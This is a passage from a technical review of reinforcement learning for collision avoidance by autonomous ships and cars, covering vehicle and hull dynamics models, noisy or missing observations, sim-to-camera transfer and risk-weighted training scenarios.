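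A count of steps with Vᵢ = 1 would be easy to produce but circular, since training minimised the same quantity. It would also miss violations of any rule that the reward leaves out, so an agent could score perfectly while overtaking in a blind bend without consent.

The most detailed counts of violations come from road traffic, and they depend heavily on how a violation is defined. Only about one in seven of the stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed was dangerous, so their Tartu policy would score very differently on obedience than on risk.

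Collision counts can miss violations entirely. At the Tartu yield lines, the policy had no collisions but violated the right of way more often than it respected it.

A useful compliance figure would cover only encounters in which a given rule applied, with each rule reported separately and the thresholds stated. Departures from a rule would need individual review, because the law sometimes requires them. The figure would also need a human baseline, since skippers and drivers break rules too. Researchers could run the same check on AIS tracks of real ships, but would have to allow for passes agreed by radio, which the tracks do not mark.

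## From point masses to real hulls and wheels

A policy can choose the correct side to pass on and still collide if the vehicle responds more slowly, or takes up more room, than it did in training. Some simulators treat the vehicle as a single moving point, while the most detailed ones calculate the forces on a hull. Each added level of detail rules out manoeuvres that the simpler model allowed.

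### Points, discs and domains

Hart and Okhrin give their point-mass agent a position (x, y), a heading ψ, a forward speed u and a turning rate r. The policy sets a forward force F and a torque Q:

ẋ = u cos ψ, ẏ = u sin ψ, ψ̇ = r

u̇ = F/m, ṙ = Q/I

A dot marks a rate of change, m is the mass (15 kg) and I is the resistance to turning (30 kg m²). Unlike the agent in the 2021 environment, which controls its sideways acceleration directly, this agent has to turn before it can move sideways. But it always travels in the direction it points, it can spin on the spot, and no drag slows it down.

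Modelling a vehicle as a disc instead of a point gives it a size, which works for a robot about as wide as it is long. For an inland vessel of 110 m by 11.4 m, the enclosing disc has a radius of about 55 m. Two such vessels would need 111 m between their centres to pass, although hulls side by side touch only at 11.4 m, so every meeting on most canals would count as a collision.

A ship domain avoids this because it follows the hull's shape. Waltz and colleagues use one that lets two tankers pass with 5.8 m of water between them. But only the other ship's midpoint counts, so a 64 m ship lying at right angles to the agent, with its midpoint 18 m to the side, would cut through the agent's hull without registering as a collision. This hardly matters while all ships follow the river, but it would matter in a harbour.

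*JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built from ship tracks in the Singapore Strait. It counts a collision when two hull outlines overlap, whereas an earlier simulator, ShipNaviSim, used a fixed near-miss distance of 555 m. In one anchorage area, half of the real voyages passed within 76 m of another hull, so the older threshold would have flagged most ordinary traffic there as near misses.

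### Wheels and tyres

The usual first model of a car is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another:

ẋ = v cos ψ, ẏ = v sin ψ, ψ̇ = (v/L) tan δ, v̇ = a

Here x and y locate the rear axle, v is the speed, L the distance between the axles, δ the angle of the front wheel and a the acceleration. A car in this model cannot turn without moving, and its tightest circle has a radius of L/tan δ, with δ at its maximum.

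The model's error is that this radius doesn't depend on speed. With L = 2.7 m and the wheel at 10°, the radius is 15.3 m. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car would need a sideways acceleration of 14.7 m/s² to follow this circle, but ordinary tyres on dry asphalt supply perhaps 9 m/s², so a real car would slide wide. An agent trained with this model can learn to rely on swerves that no real car could perform.

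One partial remedy is to let the policy command jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so that a swerve takes time to build up. Gigaflow and *TerraTransfer* (2026) both do this, and *TerraTransfer* also randomizes the size and responsiveness of its cars.

A dynamic model goes further and calculates the car's sideways speed and turning rate from the forces on its tyres. Those forces have a ceiling, and braking and steering share it:

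aₓ² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

where aₓ and a_y are the forward and sideways accelerations, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. With μ = 0.9, a car braking at 7 m/s² has 5.4 m/s² left for steering. On packed snow, with μ around 0.3, it has 2.9 m/s² for both together. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists tyre temperature, inflation pressure, load and road surface among the things that change a car's response. Delay matters too. At 25 m/s, a brake that responds 0.2 seconds late adds 5 m to the stopping distance.

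*Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) expresses the problem through the probability of a whole trip τ:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The factor π is the policy's choice of action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the last factor is how the car and its surroundings respond. Training adjusts π to suit one set of responses. If a heavy load changes those responses, the same policy produces different trips, and its old average reward no longer applies.

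Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Planning* on a policy that learns by imitating an expert driver. They trained it through a vehicle model that includes tyre forces, limits on how fast the steering, throttle and brakes can move, and lags in the engine and brakes. On the simulated routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, it scored 86.7, 3.3 points above a widely used system with a conventional controller. It also nearly halved the average jerk. The systems differed in more than the vehicle model, so the gain can't be attributed to realistic dynamics alone.

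Even a carefully fitted model can be wrong in the conditions where the learned controller drives. Wang and colleagues first calibrated their model with standard test manoeuvres, such as constant throttle and sudden steps. The learned controller drove more smoothly, in conditions the tests had barely covered, and the model consistently predicted too high a speed. The errors came from gear changes and the slow release of the brakes. They fixed this by refitting the model to the controller's own driving.

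They then changed the simulated car's mass, steering response, brake torque, tyre friction and actuator delay without retraining the policy. The policy, which received a running estimate of the mismatch as an extra input, still followed its path more accurately than the alternative, but it could not make up for lost friction. A controller can compensate for a heavier car by pressing the accelerator harder, but no command produces more force once the tyres have reached their limit. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) likewise treats actuator modelling as essential for moving a policy to a real, small-scale race car.

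### A ship in three directions

A ship has no tyres to keep it moving in the direction it points, so it slides sideways in every turn. Waltz and colleagues use a model with three degrees of freedom: forward motion (surge, speed u), sideways motion (sway, speed v) and rotation (yaw, rate r).

(m + mₓ)u̇ − (m + m_y)vr − x_G m r² = X_hull + X_rudder + X_propeller + X_wind + X_waves

(m + m_y)v̇ + (m + mₓ)ur + x_G m ṙ = Y_hull + Y_rudder + Y_wind + Y_waves

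(I + x_G² m + J)ṙ + x_G m(v̇ + ur) = N_hull + N_rudder + N_wind + N_waves

X and Y are the forward and sideways forces, and N is the turning moment. The terms mₓ, m_y and J are added mass and inertia, which account for the water the hull pushes along with it. x_G is the distance from midship to the centre of gravity.

The propeller appears only in the first equation, so it cannot push the ship sideways. In a starboard turn, the rudder pushes the stern to port and the bow swings to starboard, but the ship at first keeps moving along its old course. Water pressure on the port side of the hull then pushes the ship onto the new course, so the course lags behind the heading. The ship also keeps turning for a while after the rudder returns to the middle.

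*ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (Lesy, Herremans and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source simulator for inland and port waters with a similar model. The model leaves out roll, pitch and heave because sheltered water is calm and the necessary parameters for inland vessels are rarely published. In one experiment, a conventional planner with a simplified motion model often turned the vessel too far after a waypoint because it did not allow for the momentum of the turn.

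Making one part of a model more realistic can make the model worse overall. Pham and colleagues compared four ship models. In the simplest, the policy directly sets the ship's change of position and heading over the next ten seconds. A second model removes the sideways part of that command because large ships have no device that produces it. Policies trained with this second model reached their destinations much less often. Currents and turns push real ships sideways, so a simulated ship that can only go where its bow points cannot reproduce the recorded tracks.

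### How much river a drifting vessel needs

The drift angle β is the angle between a vessel's heading and the direction in which it actually moves. A vessel of length L and width B on a straight track covers a strip of width

W = L sin β + B cos β

| Drift angle | Tanker, 64 m × 11.6 m | Inland vessel, 110 m × 11.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 11.6 m | 11.4 m |
| 5° | 17.1 m | 20.9 m |
| 10° | 22.5 m | 30.3 m |
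| 15° | 27.8 m | 39.5 m |

Two of the longer vessels meeting at a drift angle of 10° need a combined width of 61 m, excluding any safety margin, compared with 23 m if they sail straight. A 4.5 m long car at a drift angle of 5° needs only 0.4 m more than its own width.

A current alone can produce large drift angles. To hold a straight track at 3 m/s through the water against a sideways current of 1 m/s, the tanker has to point its bow 19.5° into the current, and it then covers a strip 32 m wide. Waltz and colleagues leave currents out of the planning policy and handle them in the rudder policy, so the planning policy doesn't reserve this extra width.

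### Current, banks and other ships

Paulig and Okhrin (2023), in *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, give current speeds of up to 1.5 m/s on the lower Rhine and 2.4 m/s on the middle Rhine. In a current of 1.5 m/s, a vessel that makes 3 m/s through the water moves over the ground at 4.5 m/s downstream and 1.5 m/s upstream. The rudder's effect depends on the speed of the water flowing past it, which is the same in both directions. A turn therefore takes about as long either way, but the vessel travels three times as far along the river when heading downstream.

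Shallow water makes a hull harder to turn. In standard turning tests simulated by Paulig and Okhrin, a tanker manoeuvred worse in water 1.2 times as deep as its draught, the depth of its hull below the surface, than in deep water. Their formulas give unrealistic results below that ratio, so the program ends the episode there, which rules out any water less than 5 m deep.

When a ship sails close to a bank, the water speeds up in the narrow gap, its pressure falls, and the hull is drawn towards the bank, usually stern first. The same thing happens between two ships that pass close together. It lasts longest in overtaking, when their speeds are similar.

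A narrow channel also slows a vessel, because the water the vessel displaces has to flow back past the hull. The inland vessel in the table above, with a draught of 2.8 m, fills 32 m² of the channel's cross-section. At 3 m/s, the return flow is about 0.07 m/s in a river with a cross-section of 1,500 m² and about 0.7 m/s in a canal of 170 m². Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2022) include this effect as extra resistance in *Vessel-following model for inland waterways based on deep reinforcement learning*.

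| Effect | Waltz and colleagues (rudder policy) | Paulig and Okhrin | Hart and colleagues (vessel-following) | Lesy and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Yes | Yes | Yes, along the river | Yes | Yes |
| Wind | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Waves | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shallow water | Yes | Yes | Yes | For one of four vessels | No |
| Banks | No | No | Only as resistance | No | No |
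| Pull between passing ships | No | No | No | No | No |

The missing last row matters most for collision avoidance. In these simulators, a ship can overtake another at a distance of a few metres without either ship being pulled off course, so an agent can learn that such a pass is dangerous only from its reward.

### A learned rudder policy against a tuned controller

Waltz and colleagues compared their rudder policy with a PID controller, the standard feedback method, which sets the rudder from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In simulation, their 64 m tanker, a 1:5 replica of a seagoing ship, had to follow a straight path while a current, wind or waves pushed it from one side and later from the other. The table gives their results, converted to metres and degrees.

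| Test | Average distance from path: policy | PID | Average rudder angle: policy | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, 0.25 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.3 m | 0.6° | 2.7° |
| Wind, 5 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 0.4° | 1.2° |
| Waves, 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.8° | 1.6° |
| Current, 1 m/s | 5.8 m | 7.1 m | 2.3° | 7.7° |
| Wind, 20 m/s | 5.3 m | 5.7 m | 3.3° | 6.2° |
| Waves, 1.5 m | 1.9 m | 7.1 m | 6.0° | 8.4° |

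In the paper, the policy's mean cross-track error is 0.214 ship widths (2.5 m), compared with 0.352 (4.1 m) for the PID controller. Its rudder effort is 0.112 of the maximum 20° angle (2.2°), compared with 0.232 (4.6°) for the PID controller.

The policy was trained on currents of up to 0.5 m/s and coped with one twice as strong. But it was only slightly more accurate than the PID controller in the strong wind, and over half of its average advantage comes from the test with 1.5 m waves, which occur on few inland waterways. Without that test, its error is 75% of the PID controller's instead of 61%.

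The researchers tuned the PID controller on the same six scenarios used for testing, which favours it in the comparison. But the policy receives nine measurements of current, wind, waves and depth, whereas an ordinary PID controller reacts only to the resulting error. Some of the policy's lead may come from this extra information, which a conventional controller could also use.

Paulig and Okhrin had earlier tested a different learned policy with real depth and current data from the Rhine. In a bend of almost 180° near Düsseldorf, the policy strayed at most 4.4 m from the path, compared with 26.3 m for a PID controller. Near the Lorelei, the maximum deviations were 14.7 m and 27.5 m. On a straight canal without current, the PID controller returned to the path faster. The policy had particular trouble when it started 50 m off the path, probably because few training episodes had started that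 far away.

Both studies used the same tanker because its behaviour is well documented. Its length is 5.5 times its width, compared with 9.6 times for the 110 m inland vessel. A real barge would respond differently, and the results don't show how well either policy would steer one.

### Speed as a way out

Paulig and Okhrin keep the propeller turning at a fixed rate, and the 2021 environment fixes the forward speed. How much a car loses by being unable to brake depends on its speed. Suppose it can brake or swerve at 6 m/s² and has to move 2 m sideways to clear an obstacle. Below about 35 km/h, stopping takes less distance than swerving, ignoring reaction time. At 90 km/h, stopping takes 52 m and swerving only 20 m, but swerving needs an empty lane. Braking also helps when the car can't stop in time. If it starts braking from 90 km/h with 40 m left, it hits the obstacle at 43 km/h with less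 than a quarter of its original energy, whereas an agent with a fixed speed would hit it at 90 km/h.

On a river, a vessel steers less well as it slows down, because the rudder needs water flowing past it. *Analysis of vessel traffic flow characteristics in inland restricted waterways* (2024) recommends a minimum speed of 2.65 km/h (0.7 m/s). Hart and colleagues treat their much larger vessel as unmanoeuvrable below 2 m/s through the water.

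Their vessel-following model deals with speed and leaves out steering. The agent sets the engine power of a 110 m, 3,174-tonne vessel behind another one, and its acceleration follows from

d(m_eff · ẋ)/dt = T − W_hyd − W_hull − W_g

where m_eff is the mass including the water that moves with the vessel, T the propeller thrust, W_hyd the drag, W_hull the friction along the hull, and W_g the effect of the river's flow and slope. The agent observes its own speed and power, the gap, the difference in speed, the depth under the keel, the river's cross-section and the stream velocity. In training, random processes generate the river and the leading vessel's speed.

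To design the reward, Hart and colleagues measured the time gaps between real vessels on 60 km of the Middle Rhine over 24 hours and fitted a curve to them. The reward is highest at the most common gap, about 73 seconds on the fitted curve. The median gap is much longer, about 224 seconds, because some skippers stay far back. This difference may explain why the agent followed more closely than the real skipper in a direct comparison. Hart and colleagues attribute the closer following to a more defensive human style.

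In a simulation with real Middle Rhine depths and currents, the gap never fell below 200 m. A line of five agents also smoothed out the leader's changes of speed, although training had not rewarded this. The 2023 journal version reports greater safety than an existing model at similar efficiency and comfort. But no vessel in these tests could run its engine in reverse, so the most dangerous event was the leader suddenly cutting its power. A leader that reversed its engine in an emergency stop would close the gap faster.

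Lesy and colleagues trained a policy to steer a small passenger ferry through randomly generated port channels with four buoys and two moving vessels. The policy controlled only the rear thruster, which could not push backward and could turn by only 4% of its maximum angle, so the ferry could neither stop nor turn sharply. In 250 episodes in ports not used in training, the ferry reached its goal in 57.2% and collided in the rest.

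Most failures involved obstacles that the program had placed close to the ferry or directly ahead of it, leaving it no room to escape. Lesy and colleagues expect reverse thrust or a bow thruster to help, but tested neither. Without them, some of these collisions may have been unavoidable for any policy, so the success rate reflects the ferry's limits and the placement of obstacles as well as the quality of the learned steering.

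## What the agent cannot observe

A vessel or car can avoid only the traffic it knows about. Most of the simulators above give the policy the exact position and speed of every nearby obstacle. On a real river or road, this information comes from radio messages, radar, cameras and laser scanners, and it can be late, inaccurate or missing.

### Partial observability

Basic reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes the state, meaning everything that affects what happens next. If the observation leaves out part of the state, the problem is partially observable.

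Suppose an obstacle is 500 m straight ahead, and the agent may pass it on either side. The obstacle drifts left in half of all episodes and right in the other half. If the policy receives only positions, both situations produce the same observation, so the agent steers the same way in both. The critic can't distinguish them either. If a right turn yields a return of 0 when the obstacle drifts left and −1 when it drifts right, the critic's estimate for a right turn settles at −0.5. The estimate for a left turn is the same, so training doesn't push the actor toward either side.

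Earlier observations resolve the ambiguity, because two positions five seconds apart give a velocity and three give an acceleration. Frame stacking lengthens the network's input by appending the last few observations to the current one. A recurrent network instead keeps a memory of past observations. The most common type, long short-term memory (LSTM), learns during training what to remember.

### Removing the velocities

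In a 2021 experiment, Hart and colleagues compared three algorithms: plain TD3, TD3 with the last two observations stacked onto the current one, and LSTM-TD3, which processes the same two past observations through memory layers. They ran each algorithm with and without the obstacles' velocities. In the Complex-OA environment, which has twelve obstacles, removing the velocities reduces the observation from 50 numbers to 26, and stacking increases it to 78.

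The first test of the idea was a standard control task, balancing a double pendulum. Without velocity information, plain TD3 learned quickly but then dropped to a low level of performance, while LSTM-TD3 performed nearly as well as it did with full information.

For obstacle avoidance, every combination was trained for 15 million steps, ten times from different random starting points. The plots show the average return over ten test episodes. In Simple-OA, where the agent has to pass through a moving gap, a return of 80 means it succeeded in nine episodes out of ten. An agent that never steered would average −75, because the gap ends up in front of it only one time in eight.

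| Algorithm | Simple-OA, velocities given | Simple-OA, positions only | Complex-OA, positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Good, but never fully mastered | Rarely passed through the gap | Worse than with velocities |
| TD3 with stacking | Good, but never fully mastered | Far better than TD3, still below its level with velocities | Slightly worse than the other two |
| LSTM-TD3 | Near-optimal early in training | About as good as stacking | No better than TD3 |

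Plain TD3 fails in Simple-OA because the agent has to aim for the gap's future position. In the last minute the gap can move 300 m sideways, while the agent can move only about 17 m from a straight course. Stacking observations and using recurrence helped a lot, but neither fully made up for the missing velocities, even though two exact positions determine a constant velocity.

In Complex-OA, neither remedy helped. Hart and colleagues suggest that the recurrent agent relied on current positions alone because it had to anticipate several obstacles and work out which mattered most. The main findings held when they varied the number of obstacles, the speeds, the reward and the algorithms' settings.

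The scaling of the inputs may also have contributed. The program divides positions in Complex-OA by 3,000 m, so an obstacle that drifts sideways at 0.6 m/s changes its input by only 0.001 per step. Supplied directly as a velocity, the same drift is an input of 0.12. This is a conjecture, but it fits the group's later finding that forecasts are far better when based on changes in position than on positions.

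Despite the mixed results, Hart and colleagues recommend recurrent layers when sensors supply only positions.

### Later ways of supplying the missing speeds

The two-step method of 2023, which roughly halved collisions, puts the memory in a separate forecasting network. That network learns by comparing each forecast with the obstacle's actual next position, a much more direct signal than the reward that trains a policy's memory layers.

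Hart and colleagues may have handicapped the agents without such forecasts by sorting the obstacles in those agents' observations by distance. Whenever two obstacles swapped ranks, the same place in the list held one obstacle's position before the swap and the other's afterwards, so the difference between the two positions did not give either obstacle's velocity.

Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, used a network with two recurrent parts. One processes the surrounding ships one by one, in order of collision risk, so it can handle any number of them. The other processes the current observation and the two before it, to make the policy less sensitive to delayed or noisy data. In simulation, their 320 m tanker avoided collisions in encounters with single ships and in 18 standard situations with several ships.

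Other researchers supply the speeds directly. The policies of Pham and colleagues receive the position, speed, heading and dimensions of the ten nearest vessels within one nautical mile, along with a short history of each. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) describes a safety filter that corrects a ship's learned steering commands. When the filter used only laser-scanner distances, it failed to prevent some collisions with moving ships during training. When it had the positions and velocities of nearby ships, there were no collisions in training or testing.

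The agent can also lack information about the water. When Pham and colleagues strengthened the simulated sea current, a policy that received the local current as an input stayed close to the recorded track, while a policy without this input drifted further from it as the current grew, though it still turned back towards its goal.

### Tests with noisy measurements

Hart and Okhrin trained a policy on scenarios selected for collision risk, then tested it by multiplying every number in the observation by a random factor. The factor averaged 1, with a standard deviation of up to 0.15. At the highest noise level, a distance of 100 m typically became 85 to 115 m, and the agent still solved a majority of the test scenarios. Hart and Okhrin call the loss of performance marginal, but an agent that solves a majority of scenarios could still collide much more often than it did without noise.

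Multiplicative noise also leaves the most important measurements intact. If an obstacle is on an exact collision course, its distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. The noise also never changes the sign of an angle, so it never moves an obstacle from the agent's left to its right. Real position errors can make a zero DCPA nonzero and place an obstacle on the wrong side.

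The two-step study ran a more realistic test in the traffic near Ebeltoft. At every step, Hart and colleagues added random errors to the north and east positions of all vessels, including the agent, with a standard deviation of 0, 5, 10 or 20 m. They ran 100 episodes for each algorithm, noise level and scenario. Agents with the learned forecast remained robust, while the collision rates of the others rose sharply, especially when the oncoming vessel held a nearly straight course and the agent had to turn to starboard.

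This result is limited because the forecaster was trained on noisy positions, whereas the policies were trained without noise. The 20 m error was also small compared with the 300 m collision limit. With 100 episodes, a measured collision rate of 10% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

Both studies drew new, independent errors at every step. Such errors partly cancel over time. For example, averaging 16 readings of a stationary object reduces a typical error of 10 m to 2.5 m. Averaging does not reduce an error that stays the same across readings, so independent noise is usually an easier test.

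Independent position errors cause more trouble than a constant offset when a program calculates speed from successive positions. With independent errors of 10 m, two positions five seconds apart give a speed that is typically wrong by 2.8 m/s, nearly the full speed of a barge. The error falls to about 0.24 m/s when the positions are a minute apart. A constant offset of 10 m does not affect the calculated speed, but it can shift the DCPA by 10 m.

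Pham and colleagues found that their safety layer, which checks planned movements against constant-velocity forecasts of other vessels, stopped reducing collisions once independent position noise reached 10 m. Which kind of error is worse therefore depends on what the program does with the data.

### Faults that persist

**Late AIS reports.** A large ship moving at up to 14 knots (26 km/h) normally broadcasts its position every 10 seconds, or about every 3 seconds while turning. At anchor, it broadcasts every 3 minutes. Small craft with simpler transponders often broadcast every 30 seconds, and receivers can miss messages. Waltz and Okhrin note that AIS data may be too infrequent for crowded waters.

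The reports in Pham and colleagues' Singapore data are about three minutes apart, long enough for a barge at 3 m/s to travel 540 m. The researchers interpolated linearly between reports to get a position every 10 seconds. Hart and colleagues similarly fitted smooth curves through the Ebeltoft data. Both methods use the later report to estimate a position between two reports, but a receiver on board would not have that report yet. Interpolated tracks therefore hide the delay and can show a turn before the vessel has reported it.

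AIS transmits the position of the ship's satellite antenna. Someone has to enter the antenna's distance from the bow and stern by hand, so these values can be wrong or missing. On a 110 m inland vessel, the antenna may be only 10 m from the stern. If a program assumes the antenna is amidships, it places the whole hull 45 m too far back. Every message has the same error, so averaging doesn't remove it.

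Some craft never appear in AIS. Hart and colleagues point out that the duty to carry a transponder applies to passenger and cargo ships above certain sizes. An agent that relies on AIS cannot distinguish a rowing boat without a transponder from open water. The researchers also removed records with missing entries before training, so their agent never had to handle incomplete records.

High banks, trees and buildings on a bend can block radar's line of sight. Suppose two barges approach each other at 3 and 1.8 m/s on a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, and tall trees line the inner bank 100 m from their track. They come into each other's line of sight when they are about 870 m apart, three minutes before they meet. The barge in the Elbe simulation needs about that long for a quarter turn. If the inner bank is only 20 m away, as on a canal, the distance falls to about 400 m and the time to less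 than a minute and a half. In the Elbe simulator, other ships enter the observation at 926 m whether or not there is a bend between them.

Bridges reflect radar strongly and can hide a vessel beneath or just behind them. AIS signals often get past such obstructions, but a small boat without a transponder can be invisible to both radar and AIS.

A parked van can hide a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 14 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the system has less than a tenth of a second to detect the person and apply the brakes. At 30 km/h, it has about 1.2 seconds. The best response is therefore to slow down before anyone appears, but training gives an agent no incentive to learn this if it always receives a complete list of road users, including hidden ones.

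Cameras and laser scanners also miss people in plain view. A detector can miss the same person for seconds because the cause, such as glare or dark clothing, often persists from one image to the next. If it instead failed independently in 10% of images, it would miss the same pedestrian five times in a row only once in 100,000 cases.

Neither noise test includes faults like these. A harder test would keep each vessel's position error constant for a whole episode and omit some vessels from the observation while keeping them in the simulation. Pham and colleagues do the second part, since their agent observes only the ten nearest vessels but can still collide with the others.

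### From object lists to camera images

Most of the self-play systems for road traffic also use object lists, which contain the position, size and speed of every nearby road user. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, transferred such a policy to cameras in three stages:

1. They trained a small network, the teacher, on object lists. It followed Gigaflow's self-play method for 25 billion steps in scenes from the nuPlan driving data.
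2. A larger network, the student, learned to copy the teacher from simple computer-generated images. A new simulator, Gigapixel, draws road users as boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. The student drove all the cars, and in each situation the teacher supplied the path it would have taken.
3. They adapted the student to real photographs. For each recorded camera image, they drew the same scene in Gigapixel's simple style and trained the student to respond to both in the same way.

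The second stage uses DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student drives during training, so it gets into situations caused by its own mistakes and learns how the teacher would recover. In a comparison using a small network, DAgger took about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same score. Training the large network with reinforcement learning from images would have taken too much computation.

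In the third stage, only the part of the network that processes images changes, and the part that plans the path stays fixed. Training minimises

L = L_plan(path from photograph, path from drawing) + λ · ‖E_photo − E_drawing‖²

L_plan measures the difference between the two planned paths. E_photo and E_drawing are the lists of numbers that the image-processing part passes to the planner, and λ sets the weight of the difference between them. None of the three stages includes human driving paths in its training target.

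Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes as photorealistic images and lets the policy drive through them. The table gives HUGSIM's driving score (higher is better). DrivoR is an existing network design that chooses among 64 candidate paths, and the simpler version outputs a single path.

| Network and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
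|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, copying human driving | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Single path, self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| DrivoR, copying human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| DrivoR, human driving plus extra recovery examples | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| DrivoR, self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play helped most in the medium scenes. In the extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the DrivoR network trained on human driving did better than the self-play version. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained network tended to drive fast and outran some of the attackers, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck. Across all scenes, the human-trained network collided at an average of 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play version.

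The overall lead over the network with recovery examples is only 0.4 points, and that network scored higher on NAVSIM-v2, a second benchmark based on real images (54.7 to 50.1).

Matching the internal numbers was essential for the transfer. Without the matching term, the single-path network's average score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, and to 15.8 when the planning part could also change. Self-play contributed less, since a version in which the student drove only one car per scene scored 30.1.

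The method still gives the student no examples of slowing down because someone might be hidden. The teacher receives the object list, including any pedestrian behind a parked van, while the student receives only the images. If a pedestrian is there, the teacher brakes for a reason the student can't see, and if nobody is there, the teacher drives past at normal speed. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the student may be unable to work out the teacher's action when something blocks its view. They also note that Gigapixel's boxes and strips leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting.

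## Choosing the situations the agent trains on

An agent that rarely has to avoid anything learns little about avoiding collisions, even if its observations are complete and accurate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that dangerous events on the road are so rare and varied that ordinary driving data contain few examples of each kind. A simulator can produce dangerous situations on demand, but researchers still have to decide which kinds to include and how many.

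### What random placement produces

Many training environments scatter obstacles at random. Hart and Okhrin built one as a baseline, with five obstacles that move in straight lines inside a 35 m wide square that stays centred on the agent. An obstacle that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side, and an episode lasts 50 seconds.

They then sampled 64,000 randomly generated situations and rated each from 0 (no risk) to 1 (collision unavoidable). About 36% were rated 0 and 24% were rated 1. The agent can learn avoidance only from the remaining 40%, because almost any action earns the same reward when there is no risk, and every action earns the same penalty when a collision is unavoidable. Most of that 40% involved a single obstacle and a low risk.

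The size of the square helps explain the unavoidable cases. Suppose the agent travels at 1.5 m/s and an obstacle enters at the edge, 17.5 m straight ahead, moving toward it at 2 m/s. Their discs, each 3 m in radius, touch after 3.3 seconds. In that time the agent's sharpest turn moves it about 30 cm sideways, but it needs to move 6 m to clear the obstacle.

The 2021 environment of Hart and colleagues avoids most unsolvable situations by placing obstacles around a hidden path, but it doesn't control how hard the solvable ones are.

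### Counting the commands that end in a collision

To control the difficulty, Hart and Okhrin needed a number for it. They adopted a measure that Huang and van Gelder had proposed for ships in 2020, the share of the agent's possible manoeuvres that lead to a collision. For the point-mass agent, which sets a forward force and a torque, the calculation works like this:

1. Take 11 evenly spaced forces from −1 to 1 N and 11 evenly spaced torques from −1 to 1 Nm, which gives 121 combinations.
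2. For each combination, simulate the agent holding that command up to a time limit, while every obstacle continues in a straight line.
3. Count the command as a collision if any obstacle's centre comes within 6 m of the agent's centre, so that the two discs overlap.
4. Divide the number of collisions by 121.

Suppose an obstacle approaches slightly to the left. Four of the 11 torques lead to a collision with any of the 11 forces, and a fifth does so with four of them. In total, 4 × 11 + 4 = 48 of the 121 commands lead to a collision, so the risk is 48/121, or 0.40. If 40 of the remaining commands would hit a second obstacle, the risk rises to 88/121, or 0.73.

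Unlike the closest point of approach, this measure accounts for what the agent can do to avoid a collision. A loaded barge may be unable to avoid an obstacle 100 m ahead that poses no danger to a small robot.

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- All vehicles are discs.
- Every obstacle's track is known, and the obstacle follows it in a straight line at constant speed.
- Only collisions before the time limit count.
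- The agent never changes its command.
- All commands are equally likely.

Because of the last assumption, a risk of 0.40 is the chance of collision for an agent that picks one command at random and sticks to it. A well-trained agent might never collide in that situation, so the risk is better read as a measure of the situation's difficulty.

The constant command distorts the figure most. A constant torque makes the agent turn faster and faster. From a straight course, full torque turns it 24° in five seconds and 95° in ten, and after 14 seconds it is heading back the way it came. None of the 121 commands can make the agent turn, straighten out and return to its route, which is the usual way to avoid an obstacle. Some situations rated one may therefore be escapable by changing command, for example to follow an S-shaped path between several obstacles. The true share of hopeless situations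 in the random sample is probably below 24%. The measure can also exaggerate the risk from an obstacle off to one side that the agent would hit only by continuing to turn.

Hart and Okhrin themselves considered the constant command the most damaging assumption and planned to develop a measure of their own.

### Training on harder situations

There is no formula for placing obstacles so that a situation has a given risk. Hart and Okhrin therefore generated five million situations, calculated the risk of each, and drew from this pool to get whatever risk distribution they wanted. They placed every obstacle so that at least one of the agent's possible tracks would hit it, but not within the first fifth of the time limit, to leave the agent time to react. Each situation was one short episode, with a reward of 1 for getting through and −1 for a collision.

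Hart and Okhrin trained 21 agents, one for each combination of seven risk distributions, from mostly easy to mostly hard, and three mixes of situations with one, two and three obstacles (in the ratios 4:2:1, 1:1:1 and 1:2:4). Every 20,000 training steps, they tested each agent on the same 2,000 validation cases, spread evenly across risk levels and numbers of obstacles. Agents that trained with higher risks and more obstacles solved more of these cases. The baseline agent from the random environment solved only 70 to 75%, although they had tuned its reward and the size of its square.

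They also trained agents on narrow bands of risk, with ten agents per band. Agents trained only on risks up to 0.2 did clearly worst. Agents from the other four bands, including the hardest one from 0.8 to 1, performed similarly, and none matched the best agents from the main experiment. Hart and Okhrin suggest that agents generalise poorly from a narrow range, and that the hardest situations alone are too complex to learn from. They recommend covering the whole range from 0 to 1, with a strong skew towards high risk.

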